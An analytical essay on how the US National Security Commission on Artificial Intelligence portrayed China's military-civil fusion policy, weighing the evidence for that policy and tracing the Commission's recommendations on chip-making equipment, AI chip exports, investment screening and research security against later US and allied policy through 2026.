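# How the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence treated China's military-civil fusion

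## The Commission and its description of military-civil fusion

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) in 2018 as a temporary body to advise on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. It reported between July 2019 and March 2021. Its main concern was that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China. One reason it gave was military-civil fusion (MCF), the Chinese Communist Party's policy of making civilian and military technology, industry, people and money serve each other. The Commission's proposals relevant to MCF covered controls on exports and investment, protection of American research and talent, and closer ties between the Pentagon and American technology companies. How well those proposals fit the problem depends partly on whether the Commission described MCF correctly.

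### The Commission and its reports

According to NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 to ask the Commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for American security and defence. Members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the 15 commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four members came from large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Another member, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which later produced some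 of the best evidence on military-civil fusion.

The Commission began work in March 2019, published its interim report that November, and issued recommendations every quarter in 2020. The third set, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), contained 66 recommendations and also served as the second interim report that Congress had required. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) followed in January. In all, NSCAI posted more than 700 pages of draft material for public comment. The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and sent it to Congress and the President on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report's annexes, called Blueprints for Action, list steps for named agencies and Congress to carry out its recommendations. The tone had hardened by the final report, whose opening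 letter, NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, has Schmidt and Work writing that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

### Where military-civil fusion comes from

Commercial firms now produce much of the technology that armed forces want, and China is one of many countries trying to obtain it. This effort is generally called civil-military integration. The roundtable *China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) defines it as combining the defence and civilian industrial bases so that the same technologies, processes, people and facilities serve both. This can happen inside one factory, where military and civilian products share staff and machines. It can also happen inside one company with separate production lines, or across a whole sector, such as shipbuilding, that draws on common research.

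China first pursued integration by having weapons factories make civilian goods, which the government did from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s to use idle capacity and earn money. By the mid-1990s former arms plants were making 70 percent of China's taxis and around 65 percent of its motorcycles, but very little commercial technology had passed back into weapons. The government then reversed its aim and tried to move commercial technology into military production. Shipbuilding visibly benefited, because yards that had learned modern design and modular construction from foreign partners could build better warships. Makers of military and civil aircraft, however, stayed in separate plants with little apparent contact.

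Hu Jintao, then China's leader, was reportedly the first to use the phrase "military-civil fusion", in 2007. His successor Xi Jinping took it up in 2013 and made it a national strategy in 2015. Bitzinger and colleagues describe Xi's version as more ambitious than what came before. The government now encourages companies outside the defence sector to sell directly to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and it wants AI in particular for military use. Because much of Chinese high-tech industry still relied on imported designs and equipment, the policy also tends to direct foreign technology towards the PLA.

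On 22 January 2017, the Politburo decided to create the central Party commission that coordinates MCF, with Xi at its head, according to *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017) from Xinhua, the state news agency. The commission answers to the Politburo and the Politburo's Standing Committee. Some reference listings give February 2014 instead, apparently because they confuse two of Xi's posts. Quartz's *China’s president Xi Jinping now has a dozen titles and counting* lists February 2014 for a leading group on internet security and January 2017 for the MCF body. The MCF commission was therefore less than three years old when the NSCAI first wrote about MCF, and most of the performance figures then in circulation came from the commission's first two years or from before it existed.

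For a private firm, the policy works in stages. Officials first publicise what the military wants. The PLA's procurement department opened a tender website in 2015, and two government agencies publish an annual catalogue of projects open to civilian bidders. Officials also offer financial incentives. Bitzinger and colleagues report that Sichuan province, for example, promised firms that develop MCF products an award worth 2 percent of their research investment, up to ten million renminbi. By mid-2019 China also had 32 "demonstration bases", industrial zones with favourable terms for companies doing military-related work. A firm that wants to supply the defence sector then needs a licence and a secrecy certificate. To get the certificate, it must reorganise itself under state secrecy rules, and it must accept government inspections afterwards.

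### The interim report of November 2019

The Commission listed MCF as one of five "trendlines of concern", alongside research spending, commercial competition, military modernisation and the contest for talent. In a three-sentence entry, it wrote that China was "leveraging a growing number of companies to advance Party-state and military purposes", that the Party had elevated the concept in national strategies, and that "the distinction between civilian and military-relevant AI R&D is being eroded." The Commission warned that if the five trends continued, the United States could within a decade stop being the main base for AI research, development and application.

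The Commission worded this fairly carefully. "A growing number" indicates an increase but gives no figure. The sentence about erosion describes an unfinished process and concerns research, where the same image-recognition method may sort holiday photographs or pick out vehicles from the air. The Commission did not claim in the entry that the policy was succeeding.

The "national team" appears in a separate entry on commercial competition, where the Commission named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime as leading firms that the state was harnessing for national objectives in AI. Its example was their support for national laboratories working on deep learning, brain-inspired intelligence and virtual reality. None of this is weapons work, but a reader who conflates the two entries could easily conclude that China's best-known internet companies were arms suppliers. The Commission came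 closer to that view a few pages later, when it wrote that authoritarian governments can "compel ostensibly private companies to act on their behalf." That argument is about what the state could make a company do, and it needs different evidence from a claim about what companies are doing.

In the same passage, the Commission says the United States should "acknowledge, but not overstate or seek to replicate" whatever advantages authoritarian states have in AI. China's enormous store of data, for instance, helps with understanding Chinese consumers but may not help much with anything else.

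In a longer discussion of what it called the "China entanglement challenge", the Commission described ties between the two countries that make it even harder to see them as two opposed systems. American universities had trained many of China's leading AI researchers. American laboratories and companies depended on Chinese nationals, American venture capitalists funded Chinese start-ups, and Chinese investors, some of them state-backed, were buying into American firms. As evidence of harm, the Commission cited Justice Department figures showing that more than 90 percent of the department's cases of economic espionage for a state between 2011 and 2018 involved China, though it admitted that figures specific to AI were hard to find. It also described researchers who ran parallel laboratories in China to commercialise work done in America, and military scientists whom China had sent abroad to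 train.

The Commission weighed this against what it had heard from industry and academic leaders, who said that cutting the ties would deprive the United States of markets, talent and insight into Chinese advances, and could speed up China's own development. It concluded that "the choice need not be a binary one between cooperating and disentangling."

The entanglement passage bases its argument on espionage and the extraction of knowledge, and does not mention MCF. The omission may be an accident of drafting, but the two lines of thought do not fit together easily. If civilian and military research in China had fully merged, no collaboration with a Chinese laboratory would be safe and there would be little to balance. The Commission's search for "beneficial elements of cooperation" makes sense only if the merger is partial and someone can tell safe partners from unsafe ones.

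### From fusion to technology transfer

NSCAI's 2020 recommendations dealt largely with American institutions. Its first two memoranda, as it summarised them that October, called for doubling non-defence funding for AI research, piloting a shared national computing resource for researchers, creating a steering committee on emerging technology at the top of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and opening new routes for technical staff into government. The October 2020 interim report added further recommendations and devoted one of its five main parts to protecting American technological advantages. In its opening letter, the co-chairs described a competition "fusing national economic competitiveness, great power rivalry" and a contest between democracy and authoritarianism. The letter does not mention MCF, and "fusing" there refers to the rivalry itself.

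By the final report, the Commission was basing its argument for protective measures on a different idea. NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the Commission's online summary of chapter 14, opens its case with "state-directed technology transfer and theft". It describes a Chinese campaign, both legal and illegal, of export-control evasion, commercial deals that give access to intellectual property, cyber intrusion, talent recruitment and manipulated research partnerships. The Commission put the cost of stolen technology at $300 billion to $600 billion a year. The summary mentions MCF once, in its fifteenth and last footnote, and only because the Commission wanted to update a May 2020 presidential proclamation that used the term to bar certain Chinese students and researchers. The recommendation itself refers to people with ties to research institutions affiliated with foreign military and intelligence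 organisations, a criterion that a consular officer could at least try to apply.

In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) for the same chapter, the recommendations on chip-making equipment and foreign investment also do not mention MCF by name. They are based on the technology being dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and on "foreign efforts to acquire American know-how and technology". The closest phrase in NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the summary of the final report's first chapter, is China's "all-of-nation" approach to AI, which appears in a discussion of genetic data.

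The change of vocabulary matters because technology transfer concerns how knowledge leaves the United States, while MCF concerns what happens to knowledge, foreign or Chinese, once it is inside China. Either can happen without the other. A spy may steal a design for a purely commercial rival, and a Chinese start-up may sell the PLA software developed without American secrets. CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that illicit transfer can feed MCF but says that "these are distinct issues that require different solutions." By that reasoning, the Commission was right to base its controls on technology transfer. But its account of MCF changed little after 2019, with little added on how the policy was performing.

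### How the description holds up

Discussions of MCF often conflate three claims: that China has such a policy, that the policy works, and that it makes every Chinese firm a military supplier. The evidence differs greatly from one claim to the next.

There is no serious doubt that China has the policy. The Politburo decision, the Party commission under Xi, the licences and the demonstration bases are all on the public record. Its label, however, has changed. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Chinese leaders had rolled MCF into a broader "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", a whole-of-nation effort to advance the military. This successor hardly looks like a retreat from MCF. Xi had already used very similar words at the Party Congress of October 2017, in a passage that Bitzinger and colleagues quote, when he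 called in a single sentence for deeper military-civilian integration and for "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". The broader term seems to have since absorbed the narrower one.

In January 2021, two months before the Commission finished, there were good reasons to doubt that the policy worked. Bitzinger and colleagues describe many obstacles in the three essays of their roundtable. A civilian company needed up to half a year, and probably much longer, to obtain a supplier's licence. Weak protection of intellectual property made firms reluctant to share what they knew with state arms makers. A Chinese legal newspaper complained in 2019 that interested parties were deliberately blocking the legislation MCF required. Arms makers still sold to the PLA at cost plus 5 percent, which gave them no reason to become more efficient, and secrecy rules discouraged companies from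 taking part.

The roundtable's figures for civilian participation are low. According to official Chinese sources, less than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016. By early 2019 around two thousand civilian enterprises held licences as defence suppliers, a small number for a country with China's industrial base. Those that took part mostly made components and materials, while the big state groups kept the design and assembly of whole weapon systems. Yoram Evron, who wrote the essay on procurement, concluded that MCF had hardly changed the structure of Chinese arms procurement. He thought it contributed mainly to research, above all by giving the arms industry access to foreign know-how that civilian bodies could obtain more easily. On this last point, the sceptical reading of MCF is consistent with the Commission's worry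 about technology transfer.

Later assessments are more favourable to the policy, at least for AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, found in *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) that MCF "has made rapid progress in AI for defense applications" by building on commercial advances. This is roughly the opposite of Evron's judgement, but the two need not contradict each other. Evron assessed all military procurement, including ships and engines, on evidence that ends in 2019, whereas a small software company can offer the PLA something useful without a shipyard or a test range.

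The most detailed evidence comes from CSET's 2025 study. Its researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are firms that report no state ownership.

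Eleven of the fifteen most successful organisations were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. Among the state-owned enterprises, the electronics group CETC, the space and missile group CASC and the arms maker NORINCO won the most awards. Yet close to three quarters of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors, which won 764 contracts, more than either of the other categories. Two thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. CSET also found some universities and institutes with no well-documented defence links bidding for and winning work with clear military uses.

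If each notice represents one contract with one winner, 1,222 organisations won a single contract and the other 338 shared about 1,635. Among those 338, the roughly 250 nontraditional vendors would have averaged about three contracts each, compared with about ten for each state firm or research institution.

| Group among the 338 repeat winners | Organisations | Contracts | Contracts per organisation |
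|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | about 250 | 764 | about 3 |
| State-owned enterprises and research institutions | about 90 | about 870 (estimate) | about 10 (estimate) |

There are many small newcomers and a few busy incumbents. Counting contracts also leaves out their value, so a data-labelling job counts the same as a command system.

These figures fit the Commission's phrase about a growing number of companies better than the roundtable's description of a market closed to private firms. They do not prove that MCF works. Two years of notices cannot show a trend, and the researchers wrote that it was unclear whether the policy had caused what they saw. Private AI companies multiplied in China during the 2010s for commercial reasons, and a PLA that wanted AI would probably have bought from some of them under any policy. The study does establish that the barriers of 2019 did not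 keep such firms out.

The claim that MCF makes every Chinese firm a military supplier has the weakest support. American officials came close to making it. In the State Department's 2020 fact sheet, *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, Secretary of State Michael Pompeo warned of an "enormous risk" to national security even where the Party promises that a technology will serve peaceful ends. Another official, Christopher Ford, said in 2019 that in many cases it was impossible to deal with China's high-tech sector without becoming entangled in support for its armed forces. The Commission did not go that far, and the available figures support its more cautious position. The 2,000 licensed suppliers in 2019, or the 1,560 winners of AI contracts over two years, are a tiny share of China's many millions of companies. Published notices miss secret contracts and subcontractors, so the true figure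 is higher, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude higher for the claim to be true.

A more defensible claim is that outsiders often cannot tell which firms supply the PLA, or which ones will do so next year. CSET found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in its data were not under US sanctions. An export rule based on a list of known defence companies would cover CETC but miss most of the small firms that now also sell to the PLA.

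## Export controls and investment screening

Licensing officials usually want to know what an item is, where it is going and what the buyer will do with it. MCF makes the buyer's plans hard to trust. A Chinese cloud company can promise in good faith that its new chips will rank search results. Two years later, it might rent them to a military laboratory because the laboratory pays well or an official insists, and the American seller would probably never find out.

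US officials acted on this worry before the Commission began its work. As Tobin, Goldman and Kurata recount in *Beyond Fusion* (2024), Christopher Ford of the State Department raised the problem in a 2018 speech. A few months later the Department of Energy refused licences for civilian nuclear exports to a Chinese state-owned company, citing the risk of diversion to military use.

### The military end-use rule

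Section 744.21 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the American rule that deals most directly with the problem. It covers listed goods that an exporter could otherwise often ship without a licence. The exporter needs one if it knows, or the government has told it, that the buyer intends the goods for military use in a named country.

For China, the rule at first covered only military uses. It did not apply if an exporter sold a listed machine to an arms maker for a civilian production line. In April 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to military end users, effective that June. These include the armed forces, the police and any organisation whose work is intended to support military uses. The department also lengthened the list of goods and widened the definition of military use to cover the upkeep and production of weapons. At the same time it abolished a licence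 exception for civilian buyers in China and several other countries, because civilian and military technology there were becoming harder to separate.

The extension still depends on what the exporter knows, so it can easily miss small private vendors like those in CSET's procurement data.

### Why the Commission chose machines

NSCAI's final report concluded that end-use controls "will not be effective at preventing technology transfer to determined adversaries". Military-civil fusion implies the same conclusion, though the Commission did not base its argument on it. The Commission had worked out most of its reasoning by July 2020, in its *Second Quarter Recommendations*, which considered the parts of an AI system one at a time.

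The Commission considered algorithms the least suitable target for export controls. Many are open-source, most originate in companies or universities, and they change too quickly for a regulation to define them. Broad controls on AI software would also push American firms to move their research abroad. The Commission saw data as a more promising target for later, but gave priority to hardware. It preferred to control the machines that make chips rather than the chips themselves, because several countries can produce general-purpose chips and an American ban would mostly send customers to foreign competitors.

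The most important of these machines use lithography, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. One EUV machine cost about $120 million, weighed 180 tons and took three Boeing 747s to ship, which made it hard to steal or copy. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines are the next most advanced type. ASML had 88 percent of that market and Nikon of Japan had the rest, which made advanced lithography an unusually narrow chokepoint.

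The plan deliberately left China able to buy advanced chips. NSCAI reasoned that if Chinese factories could not make them, China would have to keep buying from American and allied firms, which would give the United States "significant leverage over China's future capabilities." In its summary of chapter 14, NSCAI said explicitly that export controls should also slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies. A buyer's honesty about its intended use would hardly matter, because civilian and military chip factories would both lose access to the chipmaking machines.

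The Commission knew that export controls could backfire. It wanted officials to estimate, before imposing any control, how long a rival would need to develop a substitute and what that would cost. It cited Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as a warning. American restrictions in May 2019 cut Huawei off from the Android operating system, and Huawei hurried to finish its own. By January 2020, a Huawei official said the company would not go back to Android even if Washington allowed it.

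### The proposals

The Commission asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a shared policy of "presumptive denial" for exports of EUV and ArF immersion chip-making machines to China. Officials would refuse a licence unless there was a strong reason to grant it. The policy would also cover specialised EUV parts such as light sources and mirrors. The goal was to stay two generations ahead of China in chip-making. Moving from 7-nanometre to 5-nanometre chips, for example, is one generation.

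The July 2020 memorandum already contained the three-country plan and the two-generation goal. It aimed to restrict chip production at 45 nanometres and below, whereas the final report described the immersion machines as capable of making chips at 16 nanometres and below, wording that could exempt some older machines from the controls. The memorandum also proposed tax credits or subsidies for American firms that bought Dutch and Japanese equipment, to make up for the sales those countries would lose in China.

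The final report proposed much lighter controls on AI chips. A firm selling very high-end chips to China would have to certify that nobody would use them for designated human rights abuses, especially mass surveillance. It would also report to the Commerce Department every quarter which companies had bought chips and how many. The 2020 memorandum had discussed such end-use controls without recommending a certificate. The seller would not have to certify against military use, although the quarterly reports would have shown officials which Chinese companies were accumulating computing power.

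The Commission also wanted the Commerce Department to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security, an overdue task required by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department asked for comments on 14 categories in November 2018 and received more than 250, but by March 2021 it had not named any technologies under the act. In 2020 the Commission called for proposed lists within 120 days of a presidential order. In its final report it proposed a deadline of 31 December 2021.

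The delay also weakened investment screening by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Investors with non-controlling stakes generally had to notify CFIUS only if the American company worked with export-controlled technology. Chinese investors made 81 deals worth more than $1.3 billion in early-stage American AI companies between 2010 and 2017, and most such deals would not have required a filing.

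The Commission therefore wanted to separate the two systems. Investors from "countries of special concern" would have to report even non-controlling investments in a new list of sensitive technologies, including AI and semiconductors. These countries would be those named in section 744.21 (then China, Russia and Venezuela) and state sponsors of terrorism. Section 744.21 was written to catch military buyers, but the Commission used it only as a list of countries. A test based on nationality suits the problem because officials do not have to prove that a particular investor has military ties. In 2020 the Commission had also suggested a one- or two-page form, because the existing short form often cost small companies tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees.

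### One machine and one chip

Suppose a civilian Chinese chipmaker orders an advanced ArF immersion lithography machine from ASML to make 14-nanometre processors, and a Chinese internet company orders a thousand Nvidia A100 AI chips. Neither buyer has a known military customer.

Under the Commission's scheme, the Dutch government would refuse ASML's application for an export license even if the chipmaker promised to serve only civilian customers. Nvidia could ship its chips once it had the human rights certificate, and would report the sale that quarter. If the internet company later rented the chips to a PLA institute for weapons research, it would not violate the certificate. Nvidia would violate the military end-use rule only if it had reason to know of the plan when it sold the chips.

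The American rules of October 2022 reverse both results. They required a licence to send chips above set performance levels, including the A100, to any buyer in China. A Chinese-owned buyer could expect a refusal whatever it promised. But the rules did not directly stop ASML from shipping an immersion machine from the Netherlands if the machine contained little American technology. They restricted American-made tools and parts for advanced Chinese factories. Americans also needed a licence to help those factories, so the chipmaker might have received its machine but lost the American engineers who maintained it.

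The 2022 rules were broader than the Commission advised on chips and, at first, weaker on the lithography machines it cared about most. They also did not meet the Commission's condition that controls be coordinated with allies who make the same technology. But they fit the MCF problem better than a certificate would have, because they did not depend on knowing who the final user was. Tobin and colleagues note that the controls came after American semiconductor technology was discovered in a supercomputer built to develop hypersonic missiles for the PLA.

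### Later policy

In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment, and in September the Netherlands did the same for newer immersion lithography machines. The Dutch government had already kept EUV machines out of China by withholding a licence. These allied controls were close to the Commission's plan, but they came two and a half years after its final report, and Chinese factories bought equipment in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, although ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders.

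The Commerce Department never produced the two lists in the form the Commission wanted. In 2022 it stopped distinguishing "emerging" from "foundational" technologies and added items a few at a time. *New export controls on advanced technologies*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a later rule that placed worldwide controls on quantum computers, some chip-making tools and other items. The rule also created a licence exception called "implemented export controls", which favours countries that have adopted matching rules.

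Nvidia responded to the 2022 US export rules by selling China a version of the A100 with slower connections between chips. In late 2023 the Commerce Department changed its performance limits and required exporters to notify it about some chips just below the new limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

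A bigger change followed in December 2025, when President Trump said after a summit with Xi that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now decide applications for H200-class chips case by case. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The exporter must certify that the sale does not breach the military end-use controls. It must also name remote users from China and seven other places, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

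These conditions are stricter than the Commission's certificate, and they do address military use. But they rely on promises and customer checks, which the Commission thought too weak to stop a determined adversary.

Chinese companies could also obtain computing power outside China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that this still applied. But a Chinese company could rent chips in a foreign data centre owned by someone else, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Commission's quarterly reports would not have covered such deals either, since they were limited to sales to China. The Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap in November 2026, with a 90-day delay,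 according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since promised to apply the rule and to make the cloud companies it supplies verify their users' identities and locations.

| Transaction | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip shipped from the United States to a buyer in China | Case-by-case decision, with the conditions above |
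| The same chip shipped to China from a third country | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| More powerful AI chip shipped to China | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| Advanced AI chip for a Chinese-headquartered company abroad | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| Advanced AI chip for a foreign data centre that rents significant computing power to Chinese firms | Licence required once the new rule takes effect in February 2027 |

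### Whether narrow controls can cope with MCF

In *Beyond Fusion*, Tobin and colleagues argue that export controls and investment screening will not remain adequate for long. They wrote the paper at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the Commission closed, and Tobin had earlier co-written the Trump administration's China strategy of May 2020. In their view, the policy of guarding a few technologies closely and leaving other trade alone is under increasing strain, because China has "systematically erased the boundaries between peaceful and military applications". They want the United States to treat MCF as part of a rivalry between political systems, to limit economic ties that affect infrastructure and warfighting, and to appoint one official to coordinate economic security.

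Part of their case is that MCF has already succeeded. They point to BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, which has 58 working satellites, and to shipyards where the aircraft carrier *Fujian* shared assembly facilities with commercial vessels. Both examples show that China can combine civilian and military industry, but they are weaker evidence of what MCF itself added, because BeiDou began as a military system in the 2000s and China's rise in shipbuilding was under way long before Xi took up MCF. Even so, the argument that MCF strains narrow controls requires only that enough technology leaks to the military to make civilian buyers unreliable.

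The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also concluded that existing rules were too weak, and in November 2023 it proposed export and investment changes meant to keep MCF from exploiting American technology. These could mean fewer licences and closer scrutiny of Chinese investment, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Roll Call reported that the review commission blamed MCF for "significant obstacles to enforcement" and wanted Congress to consider replacing separate agency roles with a single export control system. The review commission also found the limits on American investment in China's technology sector insufficient. The NSCAI's screening proposals had covered only Chinese investment in the United States, so they would not have applied to an American fund that backed a Chinese supplier to the PLA. The Treasury began restricting some American investments in Chinese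 technology in January 2025.

Enforcement against companies already on US lists has also been uneven. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed firms, then suspended the extension for a year that November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). International bodies offer limited help. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for coordinating dual-use controls, has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus. CNAS (2023) considered such bodies poorly equipped to deal with military-civil fusion because their founders designed them to address weapons proliferation.

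### The judgement on software

Later events support the Commission's doubts about controlling algorithms, but they also show that a trained AI model is different from an algorithm. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. In July 2020 the Commission classed weights as data and suggested that officials consider controlling them in future. The Blueprint for Action did not include this suggestion.

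*Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a January 2025 US rule that covered access to the most advanced American AI models as well as chips. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Enforcement pause has limits*. On 12 June 2026, the department used export controls to make the American developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The models returned on 1 July. China drafted its own controls on AI models in October.

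The Anthropic case shows that a government can restrict a model that one company keeps on its own computers, but not that it can recall a published algorithm or weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a model also does not stop a rival from training a similar one. The Commission was right about algorithms, and its 2020 memorandum was a more useful guide than its final report to what else officials might control.

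### Did the controls slow China?

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, so the evidence of their effect is indirect. Tobin and colleagues judged in 2024 that the controls had constrained China's supply of advanced chips and tools, "albeit imperfectly", and expected China's progress to continue, but more slowly than it would have without them.

In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used the older immersion type. Taiwan's TSMC was by then producing 3-nanometre chips, which put it roughly two generations ahead. The Commission had wanted a lead of that size, but for the United States. The phone suggests that controlling EUV machines alone was not enough, which supports the Commission's choice to include immersion machines.

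Industry leaders warned the Commission in 2019 that controls could speed up China's self-reliance, and that risk now looks serious. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

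The Commission had expected China's need for foreign chips to give the United States leverage. That leverage depends on China continuing to buy them, but Beijing was turning chips away even as Chinese companies' demand for computing power grew. American controls cannot be the only cause, since China was investing heavily in a domestic chip industry well before 2022, but they did give Beijing a good reason to refuse foreign chips despite that demand. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI companies in the short term and strengthened the case for Chinese chips in the long term. If so, the controls on chipmaking machines matter more than the controls on chips, because they limit how quickly China can replace the chips it refuses to buy.

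## Research security, visas and foreign talent

Export controls cannot stop a visiting scientist from learning things in an American laboratory. The Commission raised this problem in its 2019 interim report. According to Taipei Times (2021), it returned to the problem in the last draft of its final report by adding a section on university research. The Justice Department was then prosecuting at least five Chinese researchers for allegedly hiding military ties when they applied for visas.

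### Four routes out of the laboratory

The PLA's most direct way to acquire knowledge from abroad is to send its own scientists. In its Blueprint for Action, NSCAI wrote that Chinese military universities and laboratories do this to support defence research. These visitors often play down their military ties, or give their home institution an alias that does not mention defence. An American professor who looks up the alias may find what appears to be an ordinary university.

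Talent-recruitment programmes target scientists already working abroad. A programme might offer a professor money and a part-time post in China in return for duties that the professor does not report to the American university or to the agency funding the research. The Commission objected to the hidden duties, not to attractive job offers, and quoted an FBI assessment that participants are "often incentivized to transfer to China the research they conduct". About a third of the scientists in Thousand Talents, the best-known programme, were outside the United States, which was one reason the Commission wanted allies to coordinate their defences.

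Research could also leave the United States through the parallel laboratories in China that the interim report described. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report on Pentagon-funded research, recounts a similar case. In 2006 a Duke University laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged the group to work with a laboratory in China and allegedly passed Duke's intellectual property to it. By 2018 Chinese state media reported mass production of related materials for stealth. Prosecutors never charged the student. A visa check for military ties might well have missed the case, because the alleged transfer grew out of a collaboration that Duke faculty had approved.

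Hackers can steal research without entering the United States. NSCAI considered protection against cyber theft perhaps the most important layer of research security, especially for AI, because a thief who copies a trained model has nearly the finished product. The commission wanted funding agencies to reward laboratories that met federal cybersecurity standards, and the White House science office to arrange secure cloud storage for sensitive work.

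Only the first route inherently leads to the PLA. On the others, the research first goes to a Chinese university, company or hacker, and the Commission offered much less evidence of how it then reaches the PLA.

### Where the figures come from

NSCAI's most striking figure, $300 billion to $600 billion a year for Chinese technology theft, is thinly sourced. Its only support is a footnote to a February 2020 Guardian story that quoted William Evanina, then director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The footnote cites no calculation. The top of the range matches a 2017 estimate by the private US Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, but that estimate covered all countries and included counterfeit goods and pirated software. Even if the figure is right, it covers the whole economy, so it cannot show how much university research reaches the PLA.

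The Justice Department's figures are firmer but narrower. Besides linking China to over 90 percent of state-linked espionage cases, the interim report said that more than two thirds of the department's trade-secret theft cases between 2011 and 2018 had some connection to China. Both figures are shares of cases brought, not convictions, and both would rise if investigators simply looked harder at China. Attention alone is unlikely to explain a share above 90 percent, but the figures are weak evidence of how common theft is among Chinese researchers, nearly all of whom prosecutors never accused.

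### The case for openness

The same reports argue strongly for keeping research open. The interim report called openness one of America's greatest strengths and warned that imprecise investigations could cast suspicion on people because of their ethnic or national origin. It called for the closest attention to research that might help China's military and intelligence services. According to Klein in the South China Morning Post, the Commission wrote in its final report that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research". The Commission also endorsed a 1985 presidential directive under which fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible and the government classifies work that it needs to keep secret.

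The Commission's best evidence for openness was that 85 to 90 percent of Chinese PhD graduates of American universities stay in the United States, a figure from a 2020 study by Remco Zwetsloot for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Other figures are lower but cover different groups. The interim report put the share at around 80 percent for foreign computer science PhDs of all nationalities. The Institute for Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration* cites 2017 data in which at least 65 percent of every graduating class since 2000 had stayed. On any of these figures, a typical Chinese doctoral student is more likely to contribute to American research than to Chinese research. But the average may not hold for graduates of military-linked universities, whom visa rules try to identify.

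American laboratories would also struggle to replace foreign students. Foreign students make up 71 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities, according to Axios' *U.S. needs more scientists from abroad to compete with China, study says* (2023).

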